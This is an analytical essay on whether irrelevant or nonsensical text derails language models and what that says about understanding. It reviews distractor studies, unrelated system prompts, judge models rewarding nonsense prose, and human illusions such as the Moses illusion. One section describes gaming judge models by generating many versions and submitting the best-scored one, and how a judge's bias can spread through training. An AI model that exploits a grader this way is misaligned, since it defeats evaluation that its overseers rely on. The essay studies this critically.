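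On this account, the giraffe sentence should cause little trouble because, unlike the brown eggs, it doesn't suggest subtraction or any other operation. Two studies of problems in Bangla also point to related details as the main danger. In *DAGGER* (2026), the most harmful additions were quantities belonging to someone or something close to the subject of the problem. Irrelevant additions cut the accuracy of one small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, from 53.7% to 13.0% on one collection, and reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 often went wrong after the researchers added a detail that fitted the story and contained exactly one number. "Five giraffes stand under an iron sun" would probably be a harder test than the original sentence because it includes a number.

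### The remark about cats

The best-known study of this kind, *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of adding an irrelevant remark to maths problems. Its detailed results don't support the claim in its summary that adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to any maths problem more than doubles a model's chance of getting it wrong.

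They found the remark by search. GPT-4o wrote additions to 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved, with up to 20 attempts per problem, until V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked for 574 problems, and 114 of the altered versions also made DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, go wrong. When the researchers checked the successful alterations by hand, only about 60% had kept the meaning of the original problem. They then picked three remarks that could follow any problem at all:

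- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They tried these on 225 problems with R1 and with a smaller Qwen model that its developers had trained on R1's output. The paper gives most of the results as ratios. Multiplied by the baselines, they come to these error rates:

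| Added remark | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Cats | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Savings advice | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| "Around 175?" | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 4.5% | 8.0% |

If the paper numbers the remarks the same way throughout, the remark about cats had no measurable effect on R1 and only a slight effect on the smaller model.

The widely reported tripling, from 1.5% to 4.5%, comes from the last row, which counts a problem as failed if any of the three remarks led to a wrong answer. But three attempts give a model three chances to slip. If R1 makes a mistake on 1.5% of attempts whatever the remark, the chance of at least one mistake in three independent attempts is

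$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. So if the baseline is the error rate for a single attempt, as the paper's description suggests, the rate could have tripled without any distraction. The separate results for the savings advice and the hint are better evidence, although 3% of 225 problems is only about seven.

Those two remarks aren't really nonsense either. In one example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to recover the cost, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. When the savings advice was added, DeepSeek V3 answered $4,625, which would be correct if Kim saved 20% of her monthly profit and used only the rest to recover the cost. V3 apparently treated the advice as a condition of the problem. That is a mistake, but a careful student might also wonder why the advice was there.

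The question about 175 is a leading question. R1 solved a geometry problem correctly without it, giving a length of 61. With the question added, R1 ran into contradictions, noted that the problem suggested an answer around 175, and gave 175. Its reply grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420.

The paper's example for the cats, by contrast, asks for the probability of at least ten heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads. V3's answer changed from the correct 7/128 to 7/32, which is four times too large. V3 may have divided by the probability of two heads, 1/4, one extra time. That is an ordinary mistake in a probability problem, and nothing about cats would lead to it.

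Replies also became longer. With a remark added, 28% of R1's replies and 26% of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than one and a half times their original length. But a reasoning model's replies to the same problem vary in length, so some of these would have been that long even without the remark.

According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, the researchers later tested more models on 1,000 GSM8K problems, and some became up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 8%. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

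### Newer models and longer distractions

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested somewhat newer models with larger amounts of irrelevant text. They added a random document, a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, or a misleading passage that a language model had written for the particular question. These are the error rates on AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems for high-school students:

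| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.3% | 18.7% | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.0% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 24.0% | 30.2% | 30.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning version) | 17.3% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.7% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Gemini's 6.4-point rise with a random document is about two problems. But every model got worse with every kind of addition, which would be unlikely if the additions had no effect.

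The paper's headline figure, a fall in performance of up to 80%, needs more caution. It comes from testing a small model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's output, with misleading passages rather than random text. Lee and colleagues also averaged the scores from 11 tests using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. On one test, the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its overall score would have fallen by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

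So models from 2025 could still be distracted, though none of these models is current. A random document also contains far more text than one silly sentence, and often includes names, dates and numbers that a model could mistake for part of the problem. Adding the giraffe to Janet's sum would probably leave the model's error rate very close to its usual level. A researcher would have to run each version of the sum more than 10,000 times to reliably detect a small rise, such as from 1.5% to 2%.

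### Unrelated instructions

Irrelevant text can also go into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) asked whether system prompts unrelated to an exam could change a model's results.

The researchers had a language model, Qwen3.5 27B, write 24 candidate prompts that set a tone, persona, ritual or format. A filter rejected any that contained words connected with the exam, such as "number" and "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers tried the candidates on practice questions, kept the best five, and had Qwen write 24 variations on them. They did this three times, chose a winner using a separate set of questions, and tested it on questions not used in the search.

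The table compares the winners with seven standard prompts, such as ones that tell the model to think step by step or to plan first, and with PromptWizard, a program that tailors a relevant prompt to each exam. The figures are average scores over seven exams:

| Model answering the questions | Unrelated prompt | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 42.7% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
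| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7% | 37.9% | 34.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.8% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.2% | 60.1% | 68.0% |

The unrelated prompts did about as well as the best standard prompt on the two small models, and 13 points better on the largest.

Part of the explanation may be that the standard prompts did badly. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5 27B scored between 47% and 83% with them, and 92% with the unrelated prompt. A model of that size can do primary-school arithmetic, so many of the lost marks probably came from replies that were too long or in the wrong format. The unrelated prompts all required the model to answer the user's question directly, which is relevant to an exam.

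Results from moving prompts between exams also suggest that format matters. OLMo scored 90% on GSM8K with the prompt the search had found for it on that exam, but only 14% with the one found for it on multiple-choice medical questions. With the same medical prompt, Qwen3.5 0.8B got 0.13% of the GSM8K problems right. It seems more likely that the prompt made the models answer in a form suited to multiple-choice questions than that it impaired their arithmetic.

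In their main results, Batorski and colleagues don't compare the winners with randomly chosen unrelated prompts, so the effect of an arbitrary prompt remains unclear. They show that the winners are no closer in meaning to the exams than random text such as a request for a field note about a lighthouse lens. This is good evidence that the winners aren't disguised descriptions of the task, but it doesn't show that the lighthouse prompt would work as well. A search through 96 prompts will tend to find an unusually effective one. If the effects of unrelated prompts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of 96 will on average be about 7.5 points better than a typical one.

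The researchers also searched for prompts that would produce particular mistakes. On the OpenBookQA exam, the unrelated prompts made Llama choose option A 82% of the time, compared with 35% for a direct instruction to pick the first answer. But the generator built these prompts around the theme of being first, so a model that picks the first option after reading them is responding to their meaning.

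This effect mostly disappeared with gibberish prompts, which consisted mainly of digits, punctuation and clusters of consonants, plus just enough English to specify the answer format. On GPQA, the collection of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5 27B chose option A 99.7% of the time with a readable prompt and 56.7% with gibberish. But gibberish did as well as readable prose on accuracy, with 55.2% correct compared with 54.4%, while the best standard prompt reached 41.1%. The most likely reason is that the English words specifying the format produced much of the result in both cases.

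Searches for prompts that would make models answer GSM8K problems with prime numbers seem to have failed. The four models were very different, but all gave prime answers 14% to 15% of the time, probably because about that share of the correct answers are prime. The largest model gave prime answers 66% of the time when plainly instructed to pick a prime number.

Suppose a developer uses the system prompt "You are a giraffe under an iron sun. Answer the user's question directly." The chatbot might adopt a strange tone, and its exam scores could rise or fall a little, mostly because of the instruction to answer directly. The study gives no reason to expect the giraffe sentence to produce a 13-point gain, because nobody chose this prompt for its score after testing it against 95 others.

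### Nonsense handed over for a mark

A judge model can't ignore nonsense when its task is to judge it. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. Malay Mail carried a report by the news agency AFP on his work in March 2026, when the work had not yet been peer-reviewed.

Heilig started from three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from several categories, including the body, film noir and technical jargon. One of the most extreme began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". He tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, and repeated the tests many times. The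 models consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on.

AFP doesn't report the scores, which matter considerably. Scores of 3 for the plain text and 4 for the nonsense would mean the models rated both poorly, while a 9 for the nonsense would be badly wrong. Few readers would call the plain text good writing, so it is also easy to outscore. Comparing the nonsense with a good paragraph from a published novel, or with a version of itself with the words shuffled, would be more revealing.

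*What is Good?* (2026) reports that, in experiments with two models, structure and voice affected the ratings more than vocabulary did. Rewriting a passage in a generic voice lowered the score by 5.7 for Virginia Woolf but by only 0.4 for George Orwell. These results are compatible with Heilig's because his extreme versions, besides changing the vocabulary, replaced three plain statements with the rhythm and fragmented syntax of experimental prose.

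Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The nonsense could make the evaluation better or worse. This is more worrying than the literary ratings because differences in taste can't excuse the effect. A meaningless phrase may make an argument less clear, which could explain a worse evaluation, but it doesn't make the argument sounder, so it shouldn't lead to a better one.

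Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. That is possible, but the phrases could also have entered the training data from the web, or the model may have reasonably described some very odd prose.

### Whether people do any better

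Henry Shevlin, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, told AFP that nonsense can short-circuit an AI's rational judgement in this way. But he wasn't sure humans are so different. Almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots and biases, he said, so we should expect language models to have them too.

Some evidence supports this. People can find depth in randomly assembled pseudo-profound sentences. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) note in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that people in controlled studies often rate works by language models above works by humans, although the models' works can seem generic and empty. They argue that models systematically produce kitsch because of how developers train them. Readers in their own experiment found the models' stories kitschier, once the researchers had controlled for what each reader meant by "kitsch".

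Shevlin's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Heilig's result sets machines apart from people, but it is less reassuring about using models as judges. Anyone with access to a judge model can have it mark 1,000 versions of a story overnight, then submit the version with the highest mark. An author can't ask that of a human editor, and human readers differ in their blind spots. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

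The giraffe sentence can serve as a small test of a judge. Heilig's results suggest that GPT-5 might raise its mark if "A giraffe stood under an iron sun" were added to his plain story, after the rain. That would not necessarily be wrong, since the story badly needs an interesting image. But if a judge also raises its mark when "Iron a sun under an giraffe" is put in the same place, it is probably rewarding strangeness rather than the image.

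### How a judge's weakness can spread

Developers also use judge models to choose the text from which the next model learns. In that case a weakness in the judge can become a habit of the new model. Suppose a model writes stories, a judge scores them, and a new model learns to imitate the ones that pass. If $s_t$ is the share of stories with nonsense imagery in round $t$, and the new model copies the mixture it sees, then

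$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{s_t}{1-s_t} \times \frac{P(\text{passes} \mid \text{nonsense})}{P(\text{passes} \mid \text{ordinary})}$$

Suppose ordinary stories score 6 out of 10 on average and stories with nonsense imagery score 8, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 7.5. About 69% of the nonsense stories pass, but only about 7% of the ordinary ones. If 1% of the stories initially contain nonsense, the share rises to about 9% after one round, 52% after two and 92% after three. The average score also rises, so a developer who looks only at the judge's marks will see steady improvement.

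Real training is more complicated than this. Developers combine several sources of feedback, and they would presumably notice if half of a model's stories mentioned the eschaton. Smaller biases are harder to notice. If nonsense were only 1.5 times as likely to pass, its share would rise from 1% to about 7% in five rounds, which a developer could easily mistake for a change of style.

Heilig also warns that models that judge one another could pass the effect on, and AFP reports that he found it in successive versions. This fits his explanation, but versions from one company probably also share much of their training data, which could produce the same preference without any judge. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same stories, one with scores from people and the other with scores from a judge model, then have both rate Heilig's texts.

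## Whether failure on nonsense shows a lack of understanding

People who pass around a chatbot's answer to a nonsense question usually want to establish more than that it made a mistake. They want to conclude that it doesn't understand language. Their argument has two premises:

1. Whoever understands a language recognises nonsense in it.
2. Language models do not recognise nonsense.

If both are true, language models do not understand language. The argument is appealing because if someone asked a friend "How long can a giraffe live under an iron sun?" and the friend answered "About fourteen years", most people would wonder whether the friend had understood the words.

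### Why nonsense might expose a model

In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), Hofstadter argued that his questions should reveal more than ordinary ones. He wrote that GPT-3 had no concepts, only an enormous amount of absorbed text. In his account, most people ask questions that the text answers, so they get good replies and take them for thought. But no text discusses what happens to the Andromeda galaxy when a grain of salt lands on it, and GPT-3 replied that the galaxy would break into an infinite number of parts. Hofstadter called such replies "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

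This is a good reason to ask strange questions, but they don't have to be nonsense. Probably nobody has written about whether a giraffe could see over a stack of 40 pizza boxes, so a model would have no text to copy for that question either, but it has a right answer.

Hofstadter also wrote that GPT-3 babbled randomly when it had no relevant text, but his examples don't quite support this. It gave dates when he asked "when" and numbers when he asked "how many", as a student bluffing in an exam would. Failing to recognize one's own ignorance is also different from failing to understand the question, since people who are confidently wrong about history still understand the word "when".

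Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). *To Dissect an Octopus*, an overview of the debate, traces it to a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018. Their claim is that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, where form is the marks or sounds of a language. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them:

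$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Each pair in $M$ links an expression $e$ from the set $E$ to a communicative intent $i$ from the set $I$, and understanding $e$ means recovering $i$. A model trained only on text is trained on many expressions from $E$ but no intents from $I$.

In their illustration, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and replies in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what would help.

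The two arguments are stronger together. Hofstadter gives examples of a model failing on prompts its training text didn't cover, and Bender and Koller give a reason to expect such failures however much text a model is trained on. But if Bender and Koller are right that a model can't understand language because it has learned only from form, it doesn't understand "Giraffes eat leaves" any better than the sentence about the iron sun, so their argument doesn't depend on nonsense prompts.

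Their argument also applies only to systems that learn from form alone, and they allow that other kinds of training data could supply some meaning. Many current chatbots are also trained on images, and developers commonly train them on people's judgements of their replies. A list of nonsense questions won't show how much meaning such data could supply.

### Whether people recognise nonsense

Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The question is nonsense in the same sense as the giraffe one because it assumes something false, although "none" could be considered a correct answer.

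Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulates two decades of experiments on the illusion. In the first, from 1981, Erickson and Mattson showed people questions one at a time on a computer. They overlooked the wrong name 52.3% of the time, an average over only four trick questions. When the researchers printed the questions as statements and asked people to check them, the figure fell to 26.5%.

People who answer a question that contains a wrong name probably miss the mistake, rather than notice it and politely answer the question the asker meant. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, give a good reason to think so. In earlier experiments, people were slower and made more errors when they had to catch the wrong names than when they had to ignore them and answer the intended question. If they had been noticing the names all along, catching them should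 have been easier.

Forgetting doesn't explain it either. Kamas and colleagues had 27 students study the relevant facts, such as "Noah took two animals of each kind into the ark", and told them to reply "can't say" to any question that had no literal answer. On the test, the students still answered between 24% and 33% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, depending on which word of the fact the researchers had printed in capitals.

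Kamas and colleagues favour the explanation that people search their memory for an approximate match. *The Moses illusion* points out that Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures whom God gave commands involving water. The illusion disappears when Moses is replaced with Nixon. A similar-sounding name can also be enough to cause the illusion. According to *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon.

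Büttner's table also includes a case closer to the giraffe phrase, because the words themselves clash. In 1993 Barton and Sanford had people read a short passage and then asked them where to bury "the surviving dead". Only 23% noticed the problem, though some of the others may have read the phrase as "the remaining dead". In another of their experiments, 73% to 93% noticed the problem when the scenario was a bicycle crash, but only 26% to 46% did when it was a plane crash. Burial is a normal subject after a plane crash, so people were apparently using the topic as a shortcut, much as classifiers do.

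Hughes and Grieve (1980) asked young children nonsensical questions, such as whether milk is bigger than water. *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001) reports that the results suggested children try to answer such questions without asking for clarification or showing uncertainty. It would be odd to conclude that a five-year-old who says "milk" doesn't understand "milk" or "bigger". Adults who ask children questions normally expect answers, and a child can give one even while thinking the question is silly.

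Adults also give opinions on laws that don't exist. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reports that when Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious piece of legislation, 33% took sides. In a national sample, 26% to 31% offered opinions on two real laws so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them. (A more dramatic figure, that 70% of the public had a view on an imaginary "Metallic Metals Act", turned out to be apocryphal.)

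One of the obscure laws was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. According to Smith, many respondents seem to have favoured it because they wanted the government to curb inflation and the name sounded like a measure against inflation. They were wrong about the law, but they had to understand the words "monetary" and "control" to make that mistake. A chatbot that explains "levamisole dermatitis" from its parts could be making the same kind of mistake.

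*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) describes a survey that asked a broad sample of British adults how far they supported an invented "Monetary Control Bill". People who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. So in people, too, willingness to answer is separate from knowledge of the subject.

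People can also find depth in sentences that a program has put together at random. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) had people rate the profundity of grammatical statements made from buzzwords, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", on a five-point scale. This is the weakest of the human evidence, because participants rated how profound the sentences were, not whether they meant anything. A reader who found an interpretation hasn't clearly made an error, and neither has one who reads "a giraffe under an iron sun" and pictures a grey winter day. The paper also gives a scrambled version, "Unparalleled transforms meaning hidden abstract", which few readers would find profound. Much of the persuasiveness of such nonsense therefore seems to come from its grammar.

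### Whether a warning is enough

A defender of the argument can reply that human lapses are narrow and disappear once people know that some of the questions are faulty.

People's lapses are certainly narrower than GPT-3's were. People who accept Moses reject Nixon, and it is hard to imagine an attentive adult explaining how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. But a warning does not make them disappear. Kamas and colleagues warned two groups of students that some questions would be faulty. One group had to answer the sensible questions and say "can't say" to the faulty ones. The other only pressed a button to mark each question "distorted" or "normal". The researchers counted a question only if the student later showed they knew the fact in it.

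| Task | Faulty questions caught | Sensible questions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, or say "can't say" | 40% | 5% |
| Only judge the question | 62% | 11% |

The students who only had to judge still missed 38% of the faulty questions. Their better score also came mostly from a greater readiness to object. The bell-curve model applied earlier to Qwen can separate the two effects. The first row implies evidence of $d \approx 1.39$ and a threshold of $t \approx 1.64$, and the second implies $d \approx 1.53$ and $t \approx 1.23$. If only the threshold had changed, the share caught would have been

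$$\Phi(1.39 - 1.23) \approx 57\%$$

which accounts for most of the rise from 40% to 62%. Kamas and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure, on which the two groups did not reliably differ in their ability to tell faulty questions from sensible ones.

Other kinds of help reduce mistakes more. In a 1997 experiment that Büttner lists, people overlooked 18.3% of the errors when their instructions stressed accuracy and 32.9% when the instructions gave equal weight to speed. Sturgis and Smith report that in the American surveys, the share of people who gave an opinion on the unknown laws fell from about a third to about one in ten when interviewers offered the option of having no opinion beforehand. Even people who are trying hard still miss some of the nonsense.

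So someone can understand a language and still fail to recognise nonsense in it. Plausibly, though, anyone who understands a language will recognise glaring nonsense in it when paying attention.

### Whether models still miss it

If the premise about people covers only glaring nonsense, the premise about models must too. That premise was true of GPT-3 without special instructions, but no longer true of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, which reportedly handled all of Hofstadter's questions. Hofstadter's opinion has also changed, and he explains why in an interview excerpted in the forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

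Many newer models still fail to reject most of BullshitBench's questions, but people who understand English well could also miss the problems in them. Failure on nonsense would show that current models lack understanding only if they usually missed a kind of nonsense that attentive people nearly always catch. BSBench is the best candidate for such nonsense so far, but its instructions pressed models to answer, and the models it tested date from 2025.

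A sceptic can also reply that high pushback rates don't prove that the models understand, because developers trained them to object, and even a parrot could learn to say "That question makes no sense" without understanding the question.

The parrot would give the same reply to every question, so the objection can be tested by mixing nonsense with sensible questions that sound odd. "When was Egypt transported across the Golden Gate Bridge?" is nonsense, but "When was London Bridge transported across the Atlantic?" has an answer, because an American businessman bought the bridge in 1968 and had it rebuilt in Arizona. A model that had only learned to object to odd questions would reject both, as GPT-3 rejected Davis's question about muses and planets. A model that rejects only the question about Egypt, and gives the right reason, has learned more than a phrase. BullshitBench has no sensible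 questions, so a high score on it isn't enough to answer the sceptic.

But the sceptic's reply also weakens the original argument. Let $U$ mean that a system understands and $F$ that it fails on a nonsense question. Then

$$P(U \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(F \mid U)\,P(U) + P(F \mid \text{not } U)\,P(\text{not } U)}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has understanding, and expects a system with understanding to fail 10% of the time and a system without it to fail 60% of the time. A failure lowers the probability of understanding to 14%, and a pass raises it to 69%. Now suppose that training can teach a system without understanding to pass 90% of the time. Both kinds of system then fail 10% of the time, so the probability stays at 50% after either a pass or a failure.

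This defense doesn't apply to GPT-3, which had no such training when Hofstadter questioned it. Its failures were therefore stronger evidence of a lack of understanding than a current chatbot's would be, although the quiz-like prompts people gave it explain some of them.

### Failing and being unable

Even a clear failure may not show that an ability is missing. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention and what the person takes the task to be. Most readers get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although it is grammatical. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. These readers know English, and they can work the sentence out with pencil and paper.

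The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Machines sometimes fail in strange ways that people don't, and he asks when such failures reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are superficial.

The Moses illusion is a matter of performance, because the students could say who built the ark when asked directly. In another experiment, Kamas and colleagues put a related question just before the faulty one. According to Büttner, students missed 30% of the errors when that question brought out something distinctive about the wrong name, such as which sea Moses parted, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question. The extra question contained no information about the ark, so it helped only by making what the students already knew easier to use.

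Someone who admires a model could use the same distinction to excuse every failure as a lapse of performance, so that no result would count against the model. To avoid this, the person has to name what interfered and show that the model does better without it. Researchers have done so for some failures, as when Liu and colleagues' intervention made reasoning models abstain from more of the unsolvable problems. If removing the suspected interference doesn't help, a missing ability becomes the more likely explanation.

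Sceptics can make the opposite error. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", Buckner's 2013 term for the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The premise that anyone who understands a language will recognise nonsense is a good example.

Unfamiliar errors also tend to seem worse than familiar ones. A commenter on *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense* suggested that GPT-3's mistakes threw people off because they were weird to humans, and looked for riddles that humans might fail. One was the old riddle in which a red house is made of red bricks and a blue house of blue bricks. It usually ends with the question of what a greenhouse is made of, and plenty of people say green bricks, but nobody takes that as proof that they don't know what a greenhouse is.

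In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone tested whether machine errors are as unlike human errors as they seem. They showed people images that had fooled image classifiers, including meaningless patterns like Nguyen's "baseball" of red stitching on white, and asked them to guess the machine's label. People guessed better than chance. ZME Science reported this in *Humans and computers can be fooled by the same tricky images* as evidence that humans can make the same wrong decisions as a machine.

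The experiment suggests that some of the machine's strangest answers are reasonable choices from a list with no good option. The classifier had no way to answer "a pattern with red stitching", and people who had to choose from its labels often chose the same one it did. But someone who guesses that a machine said "baseball" does not think they are looking at a baseball.

The size of the agreement between people and machines is also in dispute. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed the data critically, although its reviewers noted that people's guesses were still significantly above chance. But when people choose between two labels, a large enough experiment can establish that even 55% agreement is better than chance, and that would not show that people and machines see alike.

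Researchers could do a similar experiment with text. They would tell people that a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and ask which label it gave to "a giraffe under an iron sun". If people's guesses about many such phrases matched the program's labels, the labels would show how a system chooses between two bad options. They would be little evidence of whether it could recognise nonsense if it had a way to report it.

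### Sentences with invented words

If failing on nonsense is evidence against understanding, making sense of apparent nonsense should be evidence for it. One example from research on how people interpret sentences is "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax." A reader who has never seen the four invented words can still tell from the word order and the small English words that the rom did something that made the blickit go to the dax.

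*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) has models write in languages of this kind. In one task, a model writes a 20-sentence story in English with the content words replaced by invented ones. Other versions replace only some categories of word, such as the nouns, or the main verbs but not auxiliary verbs like "have", "do" and "can".

The version with invented main verbs is harder than it sounds. "Have" is an auxiliary in "The giraffes have slept" and a main verb in "The giraffes have hooves", so a writer must keep it in the first sentence and replace it in the second. A model that does this consistently must be using something like the word's grammatical role, since the spelling is the same in both. The paper argues that its tasks show abstraction by way of meaning. They seem to be better evidence about grammar, because a writer can put "gorped" in the right place, with the right ending,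 without giving it a meaning.

*CxMP* (2026) instead tests how models interpret constructions, which are sentence patterns that carry some meaning of their own, such as the pattern in which someone acts on a thing and it ends up somewhere. When the researchers replaced the content words in their test sentences with plausible-sounding words invented by a program, scores dropped markedly for every construction. They conclude that models struggle to infer meaning from the construction when the words provide no clues.

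The drop shows that the models had been relying on the content words, as people normally do too. "The child kicked the ball to the fence" is easier for anyone than the sentence about the rom, because children, balls and fences allow few interpretations. The drop would be evidence that the models lack understanding only if it were compared with the drop for people on the same sentences. The result does limit what the story-writing tasks can show, because a model could be good at placing invented words and still be poor at working out what a sentence made of them means.

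When a model recovers the meaning of an invented word, a sceptic's objection that this is pattern matching doesn't yet distinguish the model from a human reader. Suppose a made-up passage reads, "The giraffe stood under the florn until the florn set. Then the night grew cold." A model might propose "sun" for "florn" merely because "set", "night" and "cold" often appear near "sun", but a human reader uses the same clues.

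Understanding and pattern matching could lead to different answers if the meaning of the passage went against the usual associations. The passage might continue: "On this planet, the florn never rises before the giraffe has eaten. Today it has eaten nothing. Does the florn cast its shadow?" The answer is no, because the florn isn't up. A system that only associated giraffes, suns and shadows would tend to answer yes. One question proves little, since a guess is right half the time. But if a model answered hundreds of such passages correctly, with new invented words and new rules each time, "pattern matching" would have to include working out consequences, and it would no longer be an objection to the claim that the model understands.

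### What it would take to understand the giraffe sentence

Whether any of this counts as understanding depends partly on what understanding is. Philosophers and psychologists have offered several accounts, which disagree about the sentence "A giraffe is standing under an iron sun."

On one account of understanding, to understand a word is to be able to connect it to the things it refers to. Bender and Koller make a closely related argument, since the intents in their definition of meaning lie outside language. On this account, a model that has only processed text understands neither "giraffe" nor "sun", whether it objects to the iron sun or writes a poem about it.

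A strict version of the account cannot easily explain how people understand words for things they have never perceived. Someone who has been blind from birth can explain that ripe tomatoes are red and would notice something wrong with "colourless green ideas". Most people who use the word "quark" could not pick one out. People can presumably use such words because other people's use of them connects the words to the world, and a text-trained model might have a similar indirect connection. Nobody has seen an iron sun either, so even a person must understand the phrase by combining its parts.

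The reference account becomes testable if it includes the claim that a system needs perception to recognise absurdity. Hofstadter suggested that a system combining language with vision, hearing and physical action might eventually recognise absurd inputs. The first ChatGPT handled only text, yet it reportedly recognised his nonsense prompts as absurd. So perception isn't necessary for catching nonsense as blatant as his, though it might help with subtler cases. To find out, researchers would need to train two models on the same text, only one of them also on images, and compare how well they separate absurd sentences from sensible ones about visible things.

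On a second account, understanding a sentence means being able to use it in inference, which requires knowing what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out. If a giraffe is standing under an iron sun, an animal is standing under something made of metal. It doesn't follow that the animal is made of metal, or that the sun is hot. A system that understands in this sense would draw such conclusions reliably, keep to them when the wording changes, and not contradict itself.

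Researchers have tested this prediction more than any other, because their sentence-pair tasks directly test what follows from what. Older classifiers did badly, since they still found a contradiction after prepositions had replaced most of the words. GPT-OSS contradicted itself about invented terms, and on this account that inconsistency is a gap in understanding. The students who had studied the sentence about Noah and then accepted Moses have a much smaller gap of the same kind. Someone who holds the inferential account should therefore treat understanding as a matter of degree.

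The third account, from psychology, is that readers build a mental model of the situation in a text, with its objects, positions and events, and answer questions from that model instead of from the words. For the giraffe sentence, the model would contain a tall animal on the ground and a metal sun overhead. A system with such a model should be able to work out things the sentence doesn't state, such as whether the giraffe's head or its hooves are nearer to the sun. When the situation changes, it should change only the answers that depend on the change. If "under" becomes "on", the giraffe has iron beneath its hooves but still has a long neck.

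The evidence here is less direct. The experiment with the peanut in love can't settle whether language models understand nonsense, because simple averages of word vectors gave much the same result. The internal directions that Lepori and colleagues found show that a model carries information about whether an event is possible, but not that it keeps track of where things are in a scene. A stronger test would use many pairs of absurd sentences that differ in one word, like "under" and "on", and check that a model changes every answer it should and no others. Absurd sentences suit this test because the model can't have learned the answers from descriptions of real scenes.

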